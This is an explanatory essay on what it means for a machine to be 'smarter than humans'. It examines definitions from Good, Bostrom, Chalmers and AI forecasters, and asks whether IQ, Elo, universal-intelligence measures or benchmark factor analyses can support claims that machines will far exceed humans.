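# What "smarter than human" means, and why it matters for arguments about AI risk

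## What people mean when they call a machine smarter than humans

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a machine that is smarter than people and then consider what it could do. One common claim is that such an AI could talk people into anything. The claim's plausibility depends on how much smarter the AI is supposed to be, which people making the claim tend not to specify.

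Suppose an AI is slightly better at persuasion than the best human persuader. Brilliant barristers still lose cases, and the best salespeople sometimes fail to make a sale, so the AI would presumably succeed somewhat more often than they do. Its owner could also run thousands of copies at once, which might matter a great deal in an election, but that advantage would come from the number of copies rather than from greater skill. Neither advantage implies that the AI could talk people into anything.

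A person can lure a mouse into a box with peanut butter because the mouse has no notion of a trap. If an AI could be as far above us as we are above a mouse, it might be able to get us to do almost anything, and we would be poorly placed to say how. Experiments on AI persuasion can't tell us whether such an AI is possible, because they can only test machines that exist.

"Smarter than humans" can be defined in two ways. On the degree definition, a machine is smarter than people if it is more intelligent by any amount. On the extreme definition, it is smarter only if it is so far above people that the differences among them are no longer a useful guide to what it can do. Any machine that meets the extreme definition also meets the degree definition, but not vice versa, so the two are easy to confuse. Someone might give good evidence that machines will soon outdo the best humans, then draw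 conclusions that follow only if machines far surpass them. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake when they argue that, because geniuses don't rule the world, we needn't worry about something far more intelligent than any genius.

Both definitions lean on some prior idea of intelligence. The everyday idea is roughly the ability to reach one's goals in many different settings, with the stress on "many". An ordinary person, in the example that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* gives, might play a variety of games, serve on a jury and plan for a retirement decades away. A machine that did one of these things superbly and nothing else would not be intelligent in the everyday sense. (The author of that article also calls it embarrassing that we don't understand what we mean by the word, which is a fair warning about everything that follows.)

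The AI systems of 2026 are uneven by this standard, beating experts at some tasks and failing at others that people manage. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) reported in April that coding agents had become far more useful. Yet his median date for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work was still mid-2028.

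### How large a gap the defining texts require

Most later writers build on a definition from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine has to beat even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, though Good did not specify how far it must surpass them.

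The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word "superintelligence" for much the same thing. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, and he counted social skills among these areas, along with wisdom and creativity in science. He left open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. "Much" is as vague as Good's "far". The inclusion of social skills matters for the claim about persuasion, because it makes a superintelligence a better persuader than any human by definition. The definition doesn't settle whether anyone could build one, or whether it could persuade people of anything.

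Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not count them as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, he noted that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His standard is therefore the best individual human, while other writers use groups. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "superintelligence" for capability beyond that of large collections of top human experts combined. A machine could outdo every living physicist individually and still fall short of a few thousand of them working together, so the two definitions can classify the same machine differently.

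The philosopher David Chalmers separated the small gap from the large one and gave each a name. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used three terms:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

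AI+ is the degree definition with the smartest person as the threshold, and a machine can exceed it by any margin. AI++ is the plainest statement of the extreme definition in the literature. From here on, "superintelligence" has that extreme meaning unless a source defines it otherwise.

Written out, the difference in what the terms demand is easy to see. Let $I$ be a measure of intelligence, $h$ the most intelligent human, $m$ a mouse and $x$ the machine. Then $x$ is AI+ if

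$$I(x) > I(h)$$

and AI++ if

$$I(x) - I(h) \ge I(h) - I(m).$$

To identify AI+ we only need to rank minds by intelligence, but to identify AI++ we also need to compare the sizes of the gaps between them, which requires a much stronger scale. As a simplification, Chalmers adopted a measure that gives every system an intelligence value, and he noted that someone might deny that there is any such single property.

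He treated speed as separate from intelligence, so a machine that thought exactly as an average person does, but a thousand times faster, would not count as AI+. Separating the two is reasonable, but it means the definitions leave out something of great practical importance. A rival that could do a thousand years of ordinary thinking in one year would be formidable even if it were not AI+. He also allowed that, for his argument, we could measure intelligence purely by behaviour, so we can ask whether a machine is AI+ without first settling whether it "really" understands anything.

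Chalmers introduced the terms because Good's argument moves between them. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, since design is one of the intellectual activities at which it surpasses us. This step doesn't need the word "far" in Good's definition, because a machine slightly better than the best human designers would be enough. Chalmers's restatement mentions only a machine "more intelligent than humans". He argued separately for the further claim that a chain of such machines leads from AI+ to AI++.

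Most definitions from the AI industry don't require a machine to outperform humans by a large margin. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind whose top level, "Superhuman", means outperforming 100% of skilled humans. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

A group of forecasters that includes Kokotajlo has tried to put a number on the margin. Their early wording was loose. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future, wrote of AIs "eclipsing all humans at all tasks", with no indication of by how much. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, is more exact. One of its milestones is the top-human-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually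 all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) comes later: the gap between an ASI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks. (The "median professional" here is a construction. It is the median we would get if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained for the job, which stops the bar from moving about with the size and quality of each profession.)

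"Twice the gap" needs a unit, and the forecasters use standard deviations. Imagine drawing people without limit from whatever process produced the real professionals; they suggest thinking of parallel Earths. Find the share of these people whom the AI outperforms. Then look up how many standard deviations above the median that share corresponds to on a normal curve, and call the result $s$. The condition is

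$$s_{\text{ASI}} - s_{\text{best}} = 2\,(s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{median}}).$$

Since the median is zero, this gives $s_{\text{ASI}} = 3\,s_{\text{best}}$. If the best performer in a field is one in a thousand, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, an ASI would have to be about 9.3 standard deviations above it. On a normal curve, roughly one person in $10^{20}$ would score that high, and only about $10^{11}$ people have ever lived. So although the unit is based on differences among humans, the threshold is far outside any human data, and nobody can check whether the normal curve still holds at that level. The unit also measures how rare a performer is, not how much better they do the job. Someone that rare might be enormously better than the best living person, or only a little better if the job leaves little room for improvement.

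If mice, professionals and machines could be put on one scale, an ASI that just met the forecasters' condition would also be AI++ only if the gap between the median professional and the best human were at least as large as the gap between a mouse and the median professional. Hardly anyone believes that, although people disagree about how wide the human range is. On most views, then, an ASI could fall far short of AI++, even though both are called superintelligence.

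### Three comparisons, two of them observed

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so people who argue about one reason from three comparisons.

The within-human gap is the difference in intelligence between an ordinary person and the cleverest people. We see it every day, and can ask what the cleverest people achieve that others don't. The human–animal gap is the difference in intelligence between people and other animals, usually chimpanzees or mice. We observe this gap too, but it is complicated by the fact that modern people have both better brains than chimpanzees and the use of what earlier generations worked out. The human–superintelligence gap is the supposed difference between people and a far more capable mind, and no one has observed it. Chess programs beat every human player, but only at chess.

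The gap between clever people and others and the gap between humans and animals suggest very different things about the gap between a smarter machine and us. Clever people do somewhat better than others at many tasks, but they do not run the world as a class. Humans, however, decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. For a machine just above the best human, the gap among humans seems the better guide, because we only have to extend it a little. Chalmers defines AI++ as being as far above us as we are above a mouse, so people turn to the comparison with animals. But his definition specifies only the size of the gap, and it does not follow that we would be as helpless as mice. People can suspect that food is bait, which mice cannot do, though it is disputed whether that would make much difference against a mind so far above us.

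### Two meanings of "continuum"

The word "continuum" causes much confusion. People who call intelligence a continuum may mean only that it comes in degrees, so that one mind can have somewhat more of it than another. Or they may mean that every possible mind falls somewhere on a single line running from flies through people to superintelligence.

Someone can accept that intelligence comes in degrees and still doubt that all minds can be ranked on a single scale. Physical fitness comes in degrees, but there is no good answer to whether a marathon runner is fitter than a weightlifter, or whether either is fitter than a salmon. Chalmers set out similar doubts about intelligence. There may be many ways to evaluate minds, none of which deserves to be called *the* measure. And even if one measure works for humans, because people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, those abilities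 need not go together in a machine.

Some recent work on AI describes a mind as a profile of separate abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard for artificial general intelligence and divides general intelligence into ten core cognitive domains, so a system could match the adult in some domains but not in others. *AI 2027* gives the invented example of a system that knows more facts than any human but is bad at video games it hasn't played before. That system is hard to place on a line from flies to superintelligence.

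Even if intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale, a machine could still be far better than humans at a few things that matter, perhaps persuasion or writing software. Doubts about the scale are therefore no reason to stop worrying about AI. Chalmers recast his own argument in terms of specific capacities, such as programming ability, without appealing to general intelligence.

People who accept that intelligence is a continuum may have more reason than others to expect machines far more intelligent than us. A continuum doesn't imply that machines will only ever be slightly ahead. If flies and mice are far below us on the scale, it would be odd for the scale to end just above us. Chalmers considered the suggestion that we are already about as intelligent as a system could be, and saw little initial reason to believe it. A continuum also leaves open how fast machines will move along it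 and how much each step up would help a mind in practice.

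## What a scale of intelligence can and cannot measure

The claim that machines will be far smarter than people is about the size of a gap. Anyone can assign numbers to the intelligence of a fly, a person and a machine, then subtract one from another. Whether the difference means anything depends on how the numbers were obtained, and the ones most people use rank minds without measuring the distances between them.

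### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens set out what is now the usual way of sorting scales. An ordinal scale gives only order. If we know only the finishing places in a race, we know who beat whom, but not by how much. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale has a true zero, so multiples are also meaningful, and a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one.

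A scale supports a claim only if the claim stays true however we relabel the scale, as long as the new labels preserve what it measures. Otherwise, the claim is only about the labels. We can replace finishing places in a race with any numbers that keep the same order, so they support only claims about order. We convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, which keeps equal steps equal, but a temperature that was twice another no longer is. We convert metres to feet by multiplication alone, so "twice as long" stays true.

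An ordinal scale is enough for Chalmers's AI+, which only has to outrank the most intelligent human. Defining AI++ involves comparing two gaps, which requires an interval scale. At one point Chalmers also suggests treating AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times, which would require a ratio scale. An ordinal scale is therefore not enough if "far smarter" is meant as a measurement.

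### What an IQ score measures

Test makers produce IQ scores by giving a test to a large sample of people, ranking the results and converting each rank into a number. They use a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than about 84% of people scores 115, one standard deviation above average, and someone who does better than about 98% scores 130.

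An IQ score is therefore a person's rank written in different units. About one person in 740 scores 145 or more, and about one in 32,000 scores 160 or more. A score of about 195 corresponds to one person in eight billion, which is roughly everyone alive, so no higher rank is possible. The formula puts an IQ of 1,000 at 60 standard deviations above average, or one person in about $10^{784}$, but there is no such population to rank against, so the score has no defined meaning beyond "very intelligent".

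Ranks also don't show how far apart people are. A "wealth quotient" that worked the same way would give the person with median wealth a score of 100 and the richest person in the world about 195, and the richest person would still score 195 if their fortune grew a thousandfold. A gap of fifteen points might represent the price of a house near the middle of the scale and many billions of dollars near the top. Mental ability may vary more evenly than money does, but IQ scores can't show whether it does, because the test makers' method would produce a bell curve either way.

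People sometimes extend the IQ scale to other species and machines. The political writer Richard Hanania does this in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, an essay about Bostrom's imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips because it has no other goal. He describes the continuum he thinks such stories assume: a fly has an IQ of 4, an ape 40, a normal human 100 and a super-genius 160, while a superintelligence might have a thousand or a million. Hanania concedes that the scale is meaningless by that point, but it is already meaningless for anything other than people, as we can see by working out what each score would mean for a human.

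| Mind | Number | What the number means among people |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 4 | Lowest scorer in about 13 billion |
| Ape | 40 | Lowest scorer in about 32,000 |
| Normal human | 100 | Exactly average |
| Super-genius | 160 | Highest scorer in about 32,000 |
| Superintelligence | 1,000 | Highest scorer in about $10^{784}$ |

Suppose we ignore this and treat the numbers as an interval scale of some new kind. The ape is then 60 points below the normal human, and the genius is 60 points above. A genius would be as far above an ordinary person as an ordinary person is above an ape, which hardly anyone believes. If we treat them as a ratio scale instead, the step from fly to ape is tenfold and the step from genius to superintelligence only about sixfold. So the last step is by far the largest if we subtract, and smaller than the step from fly to ape if we divide. All we can safely take from the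 sequence is its order, which we knew before anyone added numbers. (Hanania's own argument, that extra intelligence often brings little benefit, doesn't depend on them.)

### Elo ratings, where differences have a meaning

Chess players use a scale on which a difference does mean something definite. Under the system that Arpad Elo devised, a player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

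$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

where $d$ is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of about 0.64, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. If we added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, no prediction would change, so this is an interval scale with an arbitrary zero.

Elo ratings also have the advantage that their spacing can be tested. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so if Anna is rated 400 points above Ben and Ben 400 above Carla, Anna's odds against Carla should be a hundred to one, which is an expected score of about 0.99 per game. If Anna kept losing to Carla, as could happen in a game where styles beat each other in a circle like rock, paper and scissors, then one number per player would not be enough. We can't test the spacing of IQ scores in this way. A program can also earn an Elo rating far above any human's,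 as long as it has opponents who sometimes win or draw against it.

Elo still can't supply the measurement that AI++ needs. We can turn the formula round to get the rating gap from the results:

$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{E}{1-E}.$$

A mouse never scores against a grandmaster, so $E$ is 1 and $d$ is infinite. No machine's finite lead over the grandmaster could match that gap. A large rating gap also needn't mean a large gap in performance. A sprinter who is consistently a fifth of a second faster than her rivals wins nearly every race and would have a very high Elo rating for sprinting. That rating would reflect how reliably she wins but not the size of her margin.

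### Scales designed with machines in mind

Some researchers have tried to build a better measure than IQ for AI. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue that AI evaluation should aim for ratio scales. They point out that no person has zero ability, but we can cut a machine's computing power to nothing, which gives a natural zero. They wrote 18 scales for how much a task demands. Some cover abilities such as logical reasoning, some cover areas of knowledge, and others cover additional factors such as how unusual the task is. Each scale starts at zero, and they label everything from level 5 upwards "5+".

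To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues tied the levels to people. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can solve a task at level $l$, so one in 100 can solve a level-3 task and one in 10,000 a level-5 task. This is sensible for today's tests. But by the same rule, only about eight living people could solve a level-10 task, and probably nobody could solve a level-11 task. From there on, we would be extrapolating with no people to check against, just as we were with IQ. Zhou and colleagues would also like to say that a level-6 task demands twice as much as a level-3 task. By their rule of thumb, though, only a thousandth as many people can solve it. Neither description is wrong, but "twice" depends on how they chose to space the levels.

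Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to do without people altogether. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes a definition that applies to any agent. Imagine placing the agent in every environment that a computer could simulate and seeing how much reward it collects in each. Its universal intelligence is a weighted sum of the results:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

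- $\pi$ is the agent, in effect a rule for choosing each action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all the computable ones that the definition admits.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit.
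- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The weights favour simple environments so strongly that one whose program is ten bits longer than another's counts only about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter defend this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor. The disagreement matters because the environments we worry about, such as a parliament or a stock market, would take very long programs to simulate, so any one of them hardly affects the score.

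The measure has a maximum. No reward total exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no real computer could run. Call that score $M$, and let $h$ and $m$ be the scores of the most intelligent human and a mouse. A machine's lead over the human can't exceed $M - h$, so AI++ is possible only if

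$$M - h \ge h - m.$$

If the most intelligent human is more than halfway from the mouse to the maximum, no machine can be AI++ on this scale, even if it far outperforms us in practice. Nobody knows whether this is so. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only asymptotically, which means that more computing brings us closer to an agent's true score but never gets us there exactly. Building a practical test is therefore not straightforward.

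Another problem with $K(\mu)$ is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which in the theory means the choice of a reference machine. Suppose there are just two environments, chess and conversation. One agent earns 0.9 in chess and 0.1 in conversation, and another earns the reverse. If chess takes a 2-bit program and conversation a 5-bit one, the weights are 1/4 and 1/32, so the chess player scores about 0.228 and the talker about 0.053. On a reference machine that swaps the two program lengths, the agents' scores also swap, and the talker ranks as more intelligent.

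A standard theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine matters, since switching from one to another changes every program's length by at most a fixed number of bits. But a change of ten bits alters a weight about a thousandfold, and the fixed number can be much larger than ten. So unless we have a reason to favour one reference machine, we can't always rely even on the order of the scores. We can rely on it when one agent does better than another in every environment, because that agent scores higher whatever the weights.

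### How rescaling can shrink a gap

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all minds by intelligence, they could still disagree about whether a given machine was far above us. Chalmers wrote that if his own argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

We can add a mouse to Hanania's scale at 20, roughly halfway between the fly and the ape. The superintelligence at 1,000 is 840 points above the genius at 160, and the genius is 140 points above the mouse, so the superintelligence easily counts as AI++. If we then replace each number with its base-10 logarithm, the order of the minds and what each can do stay the same. But the superintelligence is now about 0.80 above the genius, and the genius is about 0.90 above the mouse, so the same machine no longer counts as AI++.

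Sound engineers use decibels, a logarithmic scale on which an increase of ten means ten times the power. They can report either figure because both describe a physical quantity we can measure. Nobody has found such a quantity underlying intelligence, so we have no independent way to decide whether the plain numbers or their logarithms give the true size of a gap in intelligence.

Chalmers responds by considering only measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence well enough that "AI++" still means something far above us. This helps a little, because it rules out some measures. Most of us feel that people are much further above mice than clever people are above ordinary ones, so a measure that made those gaps equal would look wrong. But our intuitions are based on people and animals, so they give us very little idea of how to space out minds above our own, where AI++ would be.

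### The objection that there is no single scale

The objections so far concern distances on the scale. A more radical objection is that minds don't fall on a single scale, so there may be no fact about which of two minds is smarter.

The best evidence that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, at least among people, is the general factor, or $g$. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single statistical component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores across a set of tests. Krakauer distinguishes this statistical regularity, which is well established, from the idea that a single thing in the brain causes it, which is still disputed.

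The psychologist Steven Pinker defends $g$ as a measure of differences among people but thinks it is irrelevant to AI. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Pinker responds to the writer Sarah Constantin, who asked whether $g$ could be extended beyond the cleverest humans to a superintelligence. He compares $g$ to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines may tend to have better sound systems too, he argues, but that correlation doesn't explain how engines work, and imagining a "supervehicle" with an extremely high rating won't help anyone build one. He adds that if superintelligence meant extremely high scores on IQ tests, we would have had it since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

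Pinker is surely right that we can't extend $g$ in this way, for much the same reason that we can't extend IQ. But he also calls "superintelligence" incoherent, likening it to "superpower" in comic books. We can list Superman's abilities and would recognise him if we met him, but no single advanced physiology would give someone X-ray vision, flight and cold breath.

Aaronson replied that a concept is coherent if we would recognise an example of it, whether or not such an example is possible. His own example was a mind that surpasses the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. This repeats the gap between humans only once, so it is a much weaker requirement than AI++. On whether such a mind is possible, he observed that our brains evolved under tight limits on energy and the width of the birth canal, with no selection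 pressure to be good at algebraic number theory. He answered doubts about bundling many abilities together by noting that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have mocked the idea of a single device that sends messages, plays music and keeps a calendar, as phones now do.

Aaronson's argument about the word is stronger than Pinker's. Good's and Bostrom's definitions describe what a machine can do across many fields, without assuming that a single ingredient produces all of those abilities. Pinker's comparison is more useful as a warning about forecasts. If the abilities have to be engineered separately, a machine that is superb at one of them may be no closer to having the others.

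In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) makes the same objection with animals. He asks readers to line up eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. He says there is no scientific evidence that such a line exists, and that a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions.

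*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the CITP Blog, which is run by a Princeton technology policy centre, points out that Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. Playing centre field in baseball takes several distinct skills, including running, throwing and hitting, yet every major-league centre fielder is far better at the position than the post's author, because they are better at every one of these skills. "Better" has a clear meaning whenever one side wins on every dimension. The baseball example doesn't address Kelly's separate prediction that engineering trade-offs will stop any one machine from beating us at everything.

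But winning on every dimension is a stricter test than we usually apply. Squirrels are better than people at remembering where acorns are buried, yet that doesn't stop us from cutting down their tree. A machine with a few weaknesses could be in a similar position towards us, depending on which weaknesses they were.

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, have given the fullest recent version of the objection. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens. To get one number from that, someone would have to sort all possible tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such weighting would be arbitrary. Model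 X might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, and an equally plausible Model Y would give a very different answer. (The toy example with chess and conversation is a small case of this.)

"Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence" expects AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, with odd mistakes even in the areas where it excels. An image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, which no person would do. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. The paper argues that sceptics therefore shouldn't treat one absurd failure as proof that a system is stupid. It also warns enthusiasts against treating a high IQ score as proof of broad ability, since abilities that go together in people may not in machines.

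José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers behind the 18 scales, also denies that there is any gold standard of intelligence, but he argued on the Cambridge Blog that we can't get far in judging the dangers of superintelligence without measuring intelligence effectively. He and his colleagues give each system a profile of abilities instead of one score. In their tests of 15 language models, size mostly determined how much the models knew, while the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, did better at logic and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. A single overall score would have hidden the difference between these two kinds of improvement.

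### Whether the abilities of AI systems go together

Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that the drawbacks of using a single scale depend on the facts. One number loses most of the information about different abilities if they are only weakly correlated, but much less if they rise and fall together. Researchers can check this by treating each AI model like a person taking a set of tests and calculating how much of the variation in scores a single factor accounts for. With five tests, the largest factor would account for only about a fifth of the variation if the scores were uncorrelated, and all of it if they were perfectly correlated.

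An early attempt, Burnell and colleagues' *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found several related factors. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a strong general factor in a much larger sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer also found a strong general factor. Some figures for the two 2023 studies come from a summary in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

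| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | The HELM set of language tests | Several factors; the largest, comprehension, explains 33% of the shared variation and correlates 0.51 with reasoning |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor explains about 66% of the variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor explains 75% |
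| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | The first component explains 90% |

The last three figures are all higher than the 40–60% typical of people. At first, this seems to be evidence against the idea of strange intelligence, since AI models seem to fit on a single scale even better than people do.

But a sample of AI models is very different from a sample of adults. Imagine giving a vocabulary test, an arithmetic test and a long-jump contest to children aged from four to sixteen. Older children would do better at all three, so a single factor, mostly age, would account for most of the variation. Among ten-year-olds alone, long-jump results might barely predict arithmetic scores. AI models similarly improve with each release, and Krakauer warns that this inflates the correlations between their scores. He adds that the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies tune them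 to do well on popular tests, both of which could make scores rise together without any shared ability behind them.

He also looked at models from one period at a time, which partly removes the effect of age. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 80% among seven released over the following months. Among four models released from September 2024 on, after reasoning models had arrived, it explained 64%. Krakauer suggests that skill at long chains of reasoning was becoming less correlated with breadth of recall. That would fit the idea of strange intelligence, but he calls the results provisional, and four models are very few. With four models there can be at most three components, so the first has to explain at least a third of the variation regardless of how the abilities are related.

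The choice of tests also matters. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own 75% figure partly as a criticism of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. If most of the tests resemble written exams, a general factor shows that models good at one exam are good at others, but it is little evidence of how well they would run a business for a year or calm an angry crowd. Ilić and Gignac ask in their title whether they have found intelligence or achievement. By Krakauer's account, they settled on achievement because the scores looked more like acquired knowledge than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

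A general factor also has no unit. Krakauer converts it to a score that gives 0 to the weakest model in his sample, Llama 2 70B Chat, and 100 to the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview of 2024. GPT-4 gets 58. These scores depend on which models are in the sample, and a stronger model would score above 100. So even a very strong general factor would only let us rank AI models on tasks like those in the tests, not measure how far above humans any of them was.

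### What we can claim without a single scale

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence accept that intelligence isn't one quantity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues against building superintelligence, say so in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It. They cite Ernest Davis's paper *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* as an example of the criticism that superintelligence assumes a one-dimensional quantity. They also grant that progress can hit bottlenecks and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they reply that animal intelligence isn't one quantity either, and humans have still left chimpanzees far behind. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks there can't be a huge gap without a scale. But it doesn't show that such a gap will open between machines and us, and the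 comparison with chimpanzees has problems of its own.

Chalmers avoids the problem by replacing intelligence with two specific capacities. The first, $G$, is one that a system can use to make systems with more of it, such as programming ability. The second, $H$, is any capacity we care about, such as the ability to do science or to take over the world. If $G$ keeps growing, and enough $G$ always brings more $H$, then $H$ grows too. This argument doesn't mention intelligence, but it depends on whether $G$ and $H$ increase together in machines. Chalmers regards that as an open question for each capacity, and finds a link to $G$ more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

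This removes the need for one scale covering everything, but not the need to measure $G$ and $H$. Chalmers says that $G$ *loosely tracks* $H$ if, for any level of $H$ we care to name, every system with enough $G$ exceeds it. That is mainly a matter of order, so it survives most kinds of relabelling. $G$ *strictly tracks* $H$ if, whenever system $a$ has more $G$ than system $b$,

$$\frac{H(a)}{H(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}.$$

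A statement that compares multiples can be true on one scale and false once we switch to logarithms. Chalmers's argument for ever more capable machines depends on such a statement, the proportionality thesis that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Whether the thesis holds can therefore depend on the choice of scale, even if we consider only programming ability.

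The degree definition still works fairly well despite all this. To say "This machine is better at persuasion than any human", we only need to rank performance on one task. To say "This machine is better than the best humans at practically everything", which is roughly what Good and Bostrom had in mind, we need to rank performance on each task, but we don't need to weight the tasks. When a machine is better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, as the systems of 2026 are, whether it is "smarter than humans overall" depends on how much each task counts. Two reasonable people could disagree about that while agreeing on every test result.

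The extreme definition, "as far above us as we are above a mouse", does worse. The comparison may guide our imagination, but we can't check it as a measurement without an agreed interval scale. "A thousand times smarter" is worse still, unless it means that the machine thinks a thousand times as fast or that there are a thousand copies of it. Those are true multiples, because time and number have real zeros. METR's ratings of AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete also allow true multiples.

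We can still ask whether a machine is far better than humans at a particular task if we say how we would measure it. For persuasion, we might set the machine against the best human persuaders and record how often it wins. A score of 0.99 would be a lead of 800 Elo points, which we could reasonably call far better than any human. But persuaders mainly need to win over listeners, not beat other persuaders. If the best human can persuade 5% of voters to change sides and the machine can reliably persuade 6%, the machine will win nearly every contest while failing to persuade 94% of voters.

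## What the gap between humans and other animals shows

Humans have built computers and sent spacecraft to other planets, and no chimpanzee has done anything comparable. Many people take this as evidence that a mind could be far above our own. The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* sets out their reasoning before criticising it. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Humans do things that no chimpanzee can do.
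2. This is because each human is far more intelligent than any chimpanzee.
3. So intelligence varies widely from one mind to another.
4. It would be surprising if humans were at the very top of the range.
5. So there could be minds as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

Even if humans are far more intelligent than chimpanzees, and greater intelligence than ours is possible, it doesn't follow that there is room for an equally large gap above us. Someone who has climbed 3,000 metres up a mountain in fog without reaching the summit knows that there is more mountain above, but not that there are another 3,000 metres. Still, the longer the climb so far, the more surprising it would be if the summit were only a few steps away. The argument therefore depends heavily on how far individual humans are above individual chimpanzees. Nobody disputes that humans do things chimpanzees can't, but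 the size of the gap between individuals is harder to establish than it looks.

### Degree or kind

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin wrote that the minds of humans and other animals differ "immensely in degree" but not in kind. He thought humans and the highest mammals differed less in mental powers than ants and scale insects, which spend most of their lives fixed to a plant. Yet nobody classifies ants and scale insects in separate kingdoms.

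Many later researchers have stressed the continuity between human and animal minds more than the size of the gap. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that these researchers have gone too far. They say that other animals are good at learning about relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but that only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. They think this one ability underlies much of what is distinctive in human language, causal reasoning and understanding of other minds.

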